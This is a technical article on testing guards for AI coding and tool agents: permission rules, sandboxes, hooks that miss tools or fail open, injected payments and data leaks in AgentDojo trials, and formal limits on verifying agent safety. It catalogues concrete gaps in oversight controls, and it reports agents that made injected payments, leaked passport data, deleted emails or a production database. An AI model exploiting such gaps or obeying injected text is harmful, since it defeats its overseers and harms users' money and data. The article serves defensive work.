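Claude Code has two controls that cover different actions. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself applies permission rules before a tool runs. The operating system enforces the other control, a sandbox like the one in Codex. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start.

Suppose a company wants to keep the agent from reading a folder of customer records:

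| Action | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The built-in `Read` tool opens a record | Apply | Does not apply |
| A common shell command such as `cat` names a record | Apply | Applies |
| A script opens a record itself | Cover the command that starts the script, but not the files it opens | Applies |

According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

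One deny rule can cover all three actions, because Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox settings. But this works only where someone has turned on the sandbox, which doesn't run on native Windows. A policy file could pass the same tests on two laptops, and a script could still read the records on the one without a sandbox.

Turning on the sandbox can also change a decision the team has tested. If a rule requires approval for the whole `Bash` tool, Claude Code normally asks before running a shell command. With the sandbox on, it by default runs sandboxed commands without asking. Rules that require approval for a particular command, such as `git push`, still apply.

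Coverage varies even among the built-in file tools. A rule against reading a path also blocks the `Edit` and `Write` tools on that path, but not the tool that edits notebooks. Anthropic therefore recommends an `Edit` rule for any path that no tool may change.

### The edit that missed the hook

*AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, published on DZone in October 2026, describes an interception gap that the developer Markus Eisele encountered. He was using Bob Shell, an IBM coding agent, on a small Java application. The agent was allowed to edit the source code and its tests but not the configuration file. To enforce this, Eisele wrote a hook, a small program that the agent software runs at a set point, here before an edit.

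The agent made the requested changes, and the application's test passed. But when Eisele read the list of tool calls, neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached the hook to a tool named `write_file`, but the agent had used `apply_diff`, which changes a file by applying a patch. The edits did no harm because both were to permitted files, but the hook would also have missed an edit to the configuration file.

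Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, and on the next run it blocked an edit to a permitted file. The hook looked for the tool's arguments in `input`, the field named in the documentation, but could not find that field in the live request, so it blocked the edit, as Eisele had written it to do. Eisele then made the hook accept three possible field names, as well as a path given directly. Eisele also made it resolve the path to its actual location before deciding, since a symbolic link in a permitted folder can point to a protected file.

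Eisele concludes that such guards need tests of which tools they cover, what input the hook receives, and what changes on disk. A test that handed the rule the configuration file's path would have passed from the start. Eisele noticed the false block at once because it stopped the agent's work, but found the missed edits only by checking a task that seemed to have gone well.

Interception coverage is the share of the ways to produce an effect that pass through the guard. For file changes in Eisele's project, it looks like this:

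| Way to change a file | First hook | Extended hook |
|---|---|---|
| `write_file` | Checked | Checked |
| `apply_diff` | Not checked | Checked |
| `insert_content` | Not checked | Checked |
| `search_and_replace` | Not checked | Checked |
| Shell commands | Not checked | Not checked |

Coverage rises from one in five to four in five. Rule coverage stays the same because it counts only the rules in the policy. The share of forbidden edits that the hook stops depends on which tools the agent uses, so it may not be 80%.

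Sometimes the agent software limits what a hook can check. OpenAI's *Hooks* calls Codex's pre-tool hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". As of May 2026, the hook could intercept simple shell commands, file patches, and calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents outside tools. It did not intercept web searches and only partly covered a newer way of running shell commands.

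Some actions are not tool calls. *AI Agent Governance* (Roy and Narang, 2026) describes an investigation of the coding tool Grok Build. A researcher who monitored its network traffic found the program uploading the whole repository in the background while the agent worked, including files the researcher had told the agent not to read. According to the researcher, a change on the company's servers ended these uploads in July 2026. The model had not proposed the upload, so a guard on tool calls would have had nothing to check. To stop an action like this, a team needs a control on the network connection.

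### Rules that load but never fire

A call can reach the guard without triggering the rule meant for it. In NOMOS, as in Microsoft's engine, a prohibition silently lets a call through if the fact it depends on is missing. A rule that blocks calls until a condition becomes true will block the call if that fact is missing.

Yu and colleagues found prohibitions of this kind when they compiled rules for AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. One condition, written for bank payments, checked for an unknown recipient by reading an argument named `recipient`. The compiler also attached it to Slack tools that have no such argument and to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`, so the condition was always false for those tools. In the office-work environment, five of the six rule-tool pairings had no effect, and attacks succeeded about as often with the guard (7.7%) as without one (7.3%).

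A policy test can easily hide the fact that a rule checks a field missing from real calls. If the tester invents a Slack call with a `recipient` field, the rule blocks the call and the test passes, although no real call to that tool contains the field.

NOMOS can use its argument check to find the mismatch when it compiles the rules. It then replaces the condition with a broader one that checks any target the call would affect, such as a channel, a user or a web address. The two sets of Slack rules compared earlier differed only in this repair, which stopped all 15 attacks that had succeeded without it but cut normal task completion from 57.1% to 14.3%.

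The completion rate was higher partly because one rule did nothing, so a team that relied on that rate would have underestimated how much its policy obstructs normal work. Replacing the rule also lowered the rate more than the original would have if it had worked, because the new rule no longer exempts recipients in the user's transaction history.

Yu and colleagues also applied the repair to recorded runs from Slack, travel and office work. In each of the 59 runs where an attack had executed, the repaired rules blocked at least one call the attacker had ordered.

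Some kinds of rule look active in Claude Code but have no effect. For example, it ignores a project's `.claudeignore` file and skips any rule in a settings file meant to restrict an MCP tool's arguments. It lists skipped rules when an interactive session starts and in the output of the diagnostic command `claude doctor`, so a team that runs the agent only from scripts needs to run that command to see them. Claude Code also warns about a prohibition that names an unknown tool, unless the name contains an underscore, as all MCP tool names do.

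A rule's effect also depends on which settings file it is in. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's own settings file protects a folder inside `~/.claude` instead of the project's `secrets` folder, so a tester who copies the rule into a project file will get a different result.

A name can have different meanings in two parts of the same product. In a Claude Code permission rule, `mcp__memory` covers every tool from an MCP server called `memory`. A hook has a matcher, a pattern that determines which tools trigger it. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code treats a matcher containing only letters and underscores as the exact name of one tool. The matcher `mcp__memory` therefore matches none of the server's tools, and calls to them go ahead without the hook.

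### When a denial or a crash lets the call run

Even a hook that runs and returns the right decision may not stop the call. In Claude Code, a hook can return "ask" to send the call to a person. Codex recognises "ask" but doesn't support it yet, so it reports an error and continues the call. If a team moved such a hook to Codex, "ask" would in effect become "allow", but the policy tests would still show "ask".

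Other software can also overrule a denial. Claude Code accepts mods, which are plugins that run inside its process. On a machine with neither administrator-managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused. Developers can also disable a hook in the project's settings, though Anthropic notes that they cannot disable one in administrator-managed settings.

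A guard can also fail before it answers. Claude Code reads a hook's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Anthropic explains that code 2 blocks the call, while any other error code produces a message and lets the call continue. A Python program normally returns 1 when it crashes, so a bug that crashes a hook can let through the call that triggered it. For hooks that run on a web server, Armadillo's documentation lists error responses, failed connections and timeouts as non-blocking, so these failures also let the call continue.

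| What happens to the guard | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| A Claude Code hook returns code 2 | Claude Code blocks it |
| A Claude Code hook crashes with code 1 | It continues by default |
| Claude Code cannot reach the hook's web server | It continues by default |
| A Codex hook answers "ask" | It continues after an error report |
| Someone edits a Codex hook's definition, and nobody has approved the new version | It continues without that hook |

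Whenever the call continues, another rule may still stop it. Claude Code 2.1.295 added an `onFailure` setting that makes a failed hook block the call.

### Testing the whole path

An integration test runs the agent software, the guard and the tools together. The team first lists everything the agent can do and compares the list with what the guard intercepts. Ben Greenberg's *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (2026) recommends starting from the action that matters, such as sending an email, instead of from the list of tools. The team should record which control covers each way the agent can take that action. If no control covers one of them, someone needs to decide what to do about it, even if every rule in the policy has a test.

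Testers can get realistic inputs by running the agent on harmless tasks that use each tool and saving exactly what the guard receives. They then remove private data, change the values they want to test and add the expected decisions, but keep the field names and types as the agent software produced them. In Eisele's project, one saved request would have shown which field held the arguments, so the hook would not have needed to accept several possible fields.

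The recordings should include calls that leave out optional arguments. Claude Code never matches a rule on an argument that the model omits, even if the rule accepts any value for that argument.

AgentJail's *Testing policies*, the documentation of a guard for coding agents, describes unit tests, which give a prepared input to the rules, and end-to-end tests, which send a request in the agent's format through the hook program. In its examples, the field called `hook_event_name` in the request is called `hook_event` in the unit test's input. Some part of the guard presumably converts one into the other, and only the end-to-end test runs that part.

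AgentJail's hook returns exit code 0 for both "allow" and "ask", so an end-to-end test that checks only the exit code cannot tell them apart. The test also starts at the hook, so it doesn't show that the agent software will call the hook.

Teams that use one guard with several agents need recordings from each agent. Apache Magpie connects a single guard script to at least six agents. The tool that runs shell commands is called `Bash` in Claude Code, `execute_bash` in Kiro and `run_command` in Antigravity. The script also has to signal refusals in different ways, such as an exit code for Kiro and a structured message for Antigravity.

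A test should check the result of each call. After a denied edit, it should compare the file with a copy made beforehand, and after a denied refund, it should check the account balance. After a permitted call, it should confirm that the intended change happened and that nothing else changed.

The check should cover more than the result the tester wants to prevent. In nine of the 560 attacked office-work runs with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, NOMOS refused every attempt to send the user's data to the attacker but allowed the agent to delete some of the user's emails or files, including a total of 37 emails. Comparing the whole mailbox before and after each run would have revealed the loss.

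As in the AgentDojo trials, testing whether the guard denies a call also requires evidence that the agent attempted it. A scripted stand-in is more reliable here than the model because it always proposes the call. Testers should use a disposable copy of the data, since a failed test means the forbidden action has run.

To test what happens when the guard fails, testers can stop its process, make it exit with an error, send it a request it cannot read, and delay its answer past the time limit. Each time, they should propose one forbidden call and one permitted call, then check what happened to the data. Codex's default time limit for a hook is 600 seconds, so testers should set a shorter one when testing a delayed answer.

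Before testing what happens when the guard fails, the team has to choose the expected results. Blocking every call prevents false allows, but a guard outage would stop all the agent's work. Blocking is probably right for payments, but a team might let an agent keep reading public web pages while the guard is down.

### When old passes go stale

An integration test is valid only for the tools, hooks and software versions it ran with. A new tool can give the agent another way to produce an effect that the guard already controls elsewhere. If `write_file` had been the agent's only editing tool, Eisele's first hook would have covered every direct edit. Adding `apply_diff` later would have allowed direct edits that the hook didn't cover, with no change to the hook, the path rule or any test result.

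Renaming an argument, like renaming a tool, can disable a rule. NOMOS repeats some of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, but it compares arguments only when it compiles the rules. If a developer renames `recipient` to `payee` afterward, a prohibition that reads the old name will load normally but never fire. Comparing the saved requests with the tool's current description would reveal the change.

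Software updates can widen or narrow a rule's coverage. Since version 2.1.228 of Claude Code, a rule against reading a path has also blocked the `Write` tool there. Version 2.1.268 narrowed a different rule, so that denying the whole `WebFetch` tool no longer stops the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that users publish on Anthropic's website. A team that relied on the old behaviour would have gained a false allow from the update. One policy file can also protect some developers better than others if they run different versions.

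An update that lets a guard intercept more tools may have no effect until someone changes the configuration. *ADR 0005*, one software project's record of gaps in its Codex hooks, notes in April 2026 that Codex had begun to intercept file patches and MCP tools. The project still had to add these tools to its configuration and write scripts to check them.

A team can catch such changes by storing the tool descriptions, hook configuration and software versions with each test result, and treating the result as out of date when any of them differs. This won't catch a change in what a value means. Suppose a refund tool takes its amount in cents, and the guard permits amounts below 100,000 cents ($1,000). If a developer switches the tool to dollars, the argument keeps its name and type, and the guard still makes the same decision on every saved request. It now permits refunds of up to $99,999, and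 only a test that checks the money paid out will reveal the error.

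## Why can an agent still find a route around rules that pass every test?

A guard can intercept every tool call and decide each one as its authors intended, and the agent can still reach a result they wanted to prevent. Suppose a company lets a support agent read customer records and email suppliers, because the job requires both, but wants no customer record to reach an outsider. The test suite checks that the guard allows each action, and both tests pass. But the agent can read a record and then email it to a supplier.

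### Correct decisions and unreachable results

Let *D(c)* be the guard's decision on a call *c*. If a suite lists calls *c₁* to *cₙ* with expected decisions *d₁* to *dₙ*, a full pass means that:

*D(cᵢ) = dᵢ* for every call on the list

Let *s₀* be the state of the company's systems before the agent starts. Each allowed call can change that state. The policy is safe if no sequence of allowed calls leads from *s₀* to a forbidden state.

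Adding more single-call tests to the suite doesn't close this gap. Neither does a proof about every possible call, such as Cedar's toolkit can provide, if it considers each call alone. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard written in the proof language Lean and instead treats guarding as control over changes of state.

Testing every sequence of calls soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools can make 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences of five calls. If each tool has just ten possible sets of arguments, there are 320 billion. A guard as fast as NOMOS could check the 3.2 million sequences in under a minute. But somebody also has to determine which sequences end badly, and a person who spent one minute on each would need six years without a break.

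### One effect, many descriptions

A rule usually names an action, but its author wants to prevent an effect that other actions can also cause. For example, a rule against `delete_file` is meant to preserve a file's contents, but a tool that replaces the contents can also destroy them. The guard checks the replacement call and allows it because the agent needs to edit files. This is a different problem from a call that never reaches the guard.

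Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, so somebody has to find them all. A policy test that tries only the obvious way to send a message will pass whether or not the rule covers the others.

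The problem is worst when the agent can write and run its own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like another dangerous program, whether known or unknown. Every program has infinitely many such equivalents, since a programmer can always add instructions that never run. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no algorithm can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program belongs to this group. A list of forbidden commands therefore cannot block every way to produce an effect once the policy allows a general-purpose language, as the Codex users' policy did when they permitted every command beginning with `python`.

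### Harmless steps that combine

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains an attacker's instructions. After reading it, the agent reads a sensitive internal file and then tries to email an outsider. An email is harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but not if it also depends on the sensitive file. The tool's name and the recipient's address may be the same in both cases.

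*ToolGuardian* gives other combinations, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside service. A test suite can cover these as workflows, but only if somebody thinks of them.

The steps may also belong to different agents. Franco and Gershenson report that agents provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might be allowed to read customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, and another to email the folder's contents to suppliers. Each agent's policy can pass its own test suite even though the two agents together can send customer information to suppliers.

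Schneider's finding that several monitors on one system jointly enforce all their policies applies when the monitors watch the same sequence of events. If each agent has a separate guard, no guard observes the whole route.

### A permitted payment for the wrong purpose

Sometimes a single allowed call is enough to get around the rules. In NOMOS's AgentDojo banking trial, one of the attacker's goals was to obtain a customer's private information through a payment. The guard refused payments to the attacker's account. In eight of the 288 attacked runs, the agent then made the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, usually the dinner companion whose details the attacker wanted.

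The attacker received nothing, so the benchmark counted no successful attack, but the customer lost a total of $710. When Llama-3.3-70B was the agent, it made the same kind of payment in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Most of that came from four payments of $10,000 in a task where the customer had only asked a question.

NOMOS's recipient rule allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, and it worked as written. The policy also forbids changes that the customer did not ask for, but its check counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. The result is therefore partly due to a weak rule that a good test could have exposed. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but have not tested such a rule.

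In a cleaner example from a travel run, the user had asked the agent to email a certain address, and the injected text got the agent to send the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The policy forbids sending such details only when the user has not named the address. The user had named this one, so the call complied with both the written policy and the compiled rule.

The survey *SoK* (2025) points out that an agent with access to email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. A rule that checks only whether the agent may read email will either allow both or block both.

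### Can an algorithm find every bad route?

Computer scientists studied this question long before AI agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. Commands check the table for certain rights and, if those rights are present, change the table.

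In one example, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes Sam its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it. The researchers call it a "leak" when a command puts a right in a cell of the permissions table that did not have it before. Many leaks are intentional, like Joe's permission. To find the harmful ones, an analyst removes the trusted users from the table and then checks whether some sequence of commands could still give the right to anyone new.

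Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof turns the table into a computer:

1. Each user in the table stands for one cell of the computer's memory, and ownership links the cells in order.
2. Special rights record the symbol in each cell, the computer's current state and its position in memory.
3. Each command carries out one instruction by changing these rights, and some commands create a new user when the computer needs more memory.
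4. One particular right appears only if the computer reaches its final state.

An algorithm that could always predict whether this right leaks could also predict whether any given program reaches its final state. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

In a restricted system where every command makes only one basic change, an algorithm can always determine whether a right leaks. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is and published a corrected proof. But the restriction rules out a command that creates a file and makes someone its owner, because that takes two changes. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that such restricted systems are not very realistic.

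An algorithm also exists if no command can create new users or objects, because the table then has finitely many possible states. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the table.

Other restrictions make it easy to decide whether a system is safe. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. The 1976 proof shows that no single algorithm can decide safety for every system, but a team can still prove that its own system is safe.

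The result matters most for agents whose tools can change permissions, for example by sharing folders, inviting users or creating accounts. The model covers who holds which rights but not what they do with the data, so a system with no leaked rights can still let an authorised agent email a customer's record.

### What the newer proofs add

Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to agents that run programs. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program and input. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make the prediction, but the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

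A guard can, however, assume that the agent may propose anything, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. Verification then only requires checking whether allowed calls can lead to a forbidden state. This may be easy if the agent has a few fixed tools and cannot run its own code, even if the model is unpredictable. The title's claim that agent safety "cannot be verified" is therefore too broad for such an agent.

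In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must approve programs before they run. One example is a program that checks even numbers in turn and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Tests of up to a million steps all passed.

Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. With a time limit, it is possible to determine whether a program takes a forbidden action before the limit, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs almost that much time.

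These are worst cases. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it and was not typical, but attackers could write such programs deliberately. The gatekeeper can also refuse any program it cannot prove safe, though this will block some safe programs. Pérez-Acle suggests deciding which programs the gatekeeper must allow and which it must refuse, then finding a checkable list that includes all of the first group and none of the second.

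### What a guard can enforce by watching

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor knows the steps so far, but not what will happen later or what would have happened in other circumstances. It can enforce a policy only if:

- each run complies or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs
- nothing that happens after a violation can undo it
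- every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They include many rules that depend on what a program has already done. For example, to forbid sending after reading a file, the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read one. After the program reads a file, the monitor blocks any attempt to send.

Some common goals for agents do not qualify:

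| Goal | Can a monitor enforce exactly this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | Yes | The forbidden step is visible when the agent attempts it |
| No more than $5,000 in transfers per session | Yes | The monitor can keep a running total |
| Messages reveal nothing about a confidential record | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different |
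| Every customer who pays eventually receives the service | No | The service could still arrive after any delay |

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent reads the confidential record. This prevents the leak but also blocks unrelated messages. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all.

A monitor can also fail to enforce a safety property if it cannot control the relevant event. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time still passes, so it cannot keep the wait within the limit.

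Rules about purpose are also hard to enforce, but for a different reason: the guard has to understand text. The conversation may contain everything needed to judge whether a payment serves the customer's request, but the guard can't use that information without understanding it. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), monitors that check only the structure of calls can't enforce rules about the meaning of free text. A language model can apply such rules, but it will sometimes make mistakes.

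### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

The most direct way to remove routes is to deny everything by default and give the agent only what its task requires. With four tools instead of 20, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five calls instead of 3.2 million. Limiting what a tool can do can help as much as reducing the number of tools. If the support agent's email tool can write only to the customer whose case is open, the agent cannot use it to send that customer's record to a supplier.

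An agent needs different tools for different tasks. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy that covers every task is too broad to stop attacks, while one written for a single task is too narrow for the others. Their guard, Progent, therefore updates its policy during each task. It automatically applies changes that only remove permissions but requires approval for any that add them. In the AgentDojo trials, only 6% of updates needed approval.

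This keeps the agent from gaining permissions unnoticed, but the person or program that approves an addition can still be wrong. It also can't stop the agent from misusing a permission that the task requires.

Removing whole tools can stop an agent from completing normal tasks. AgentDojo includes a defence that selects tools for each task but does not check individual calls. In Yu and colleagues' banking trial, it lowered attack success from 46.5% to 11.8%, but the share of normal tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 58.3%. NOMOS checks each call and did better on both measures. A team will therefore probably need time to work out which tools each task needs and which arguments to restrict.

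### Rules about history and data origin

A guard that remembers earlier events can block a combination of tools while leaving each tool available. In *Sapien* (2026), a call may run only if it continues a sequence the policy permits. *MENTOR* (2026) combines rules about the order of calls with limits on their arguments, and its refusal messages include the call that must come first or suggested corrections to the arguments.

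FORGE, the guard by Palumbo and colleagues, also tracks where information came from. In the vendor example, it blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. It still allows an email that depends only on the public document, so it is less restrictive than a rule that forbids all messages after the agent reads a file.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example of why policy rules need to be written carefully. An agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The policy requires that the text be public, that the address come from a trusted directory and that the agent make no more than one attempt. These rules still allow the agent to send Alice unrelated public text.

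The researchers then require the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. But the agent could run that tool on an attacker's document instead of the report, and the result would pass. A further rule requires the tool's input to come from the report, which blocks this route and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. Each rule closes a route that somebody had to notice in the previous version.

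The guard also depends on accurate records of where data came from. Developers have to label data sources and declare what each tool reads and changes. If a tool reads a confidential file that developers didn't declare, the guard may treat the output as public. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

A genuine origin can still be a poor reason to trust data. The known-payee rule relies on the transaction history, so anyone who can influence that history may be able to influence the rule's result. Yu and colleagues recommend extra conditions, such as checking the direction and age of past transactions or asking the customer to confirm.

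Origin rules can also block ordinary work. In the Slack trial, NOMOS blocked legitimate links along with the attacker's. No adjustment within its rule could separate the two, because the rule checked only whether the user had named the link.

### Limits below the tools

A limit can also apply where the effect occurs. If the agent's database account can only read, no tool or script that uses the account can delete data, however the agent describes the action. Baracaldo argues that access controls like this, instead of written instructions, should have restricted the coding agent that deleted a production database.

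Such limits remove many routes at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. A bank limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped each of the four $10,000 payments in the Llama trial, even though the guard accepted the recipient. It would not have stopped the smaller payments in the gemma trial.

However, lower layers usually have little information about the task. A database can distinguish a read from a deletion, but not whether a particular read helps the customer. Palumbo and colleagues criticise sandboxes for this reason, since a ban on all external email also blocks legitimate messages. A limit on one account or system also doesn't restrict any others, so the agent can still delete data if it has a second account with permission to do so.

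### Checking every sequence in a small model

The team can check the system exhaustively if it can describe it with a few facts. For the support agent, these could be whether it has read a record and whether a record has reached an outsider. A program starts with both false, tries every allowed call and records each new state. It then does the same from each new state until it finds no more.

In this model, the program finds the forbidden result after two calls, a read and then a send. Many sequences of calls lead to the same state, and two yes-or-no facts allow only four states, so the program doesn't need to examine millions of sequences. But each added fact doubles the number of states, and 30 facts allow about a billion.

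This method can reveal faults that tests of single calls cannot. In an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy has two permissions, in this order: one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. The guard uses the first permission that fits, and each works only once. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file:

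| Deletions attempted | Original policy | After widening the first permission |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | A allowed, B denied |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A | Second denied | Both allowed |
| B, then B | Second denied | Second denied |

From a fresh start, both policies allow a single deletion of either file, so single-call tests show no difference between them. But the edit creates a false block in the first row and a false allow in the third, because deleting A now uses up the wider permission. The agent can then delete A again but not B.

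The researchers check separately that useful sequences still work and that forbidden ones remain impossible. Of the 51 policy edits they wrote, all 21 that preserved every existing workflow passed their checks, and none of the 30 that broke one did. But an edit can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. When they raised the limit on sending the report, all the old sequences still worked, but the agent could also send it a second time.

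The program looks for forbidden sequences by searching a finite model that the team supplies, and the researchers replay what it finds on the tools. The results depend on that model, which must include every relevant tool result and every decision a reviewer might make. The researchers' proofs also assume that calls run one at a time. If the agent sends two calls at once, or has a tool that the model leaves out, it may have a route that the search didn't cover.
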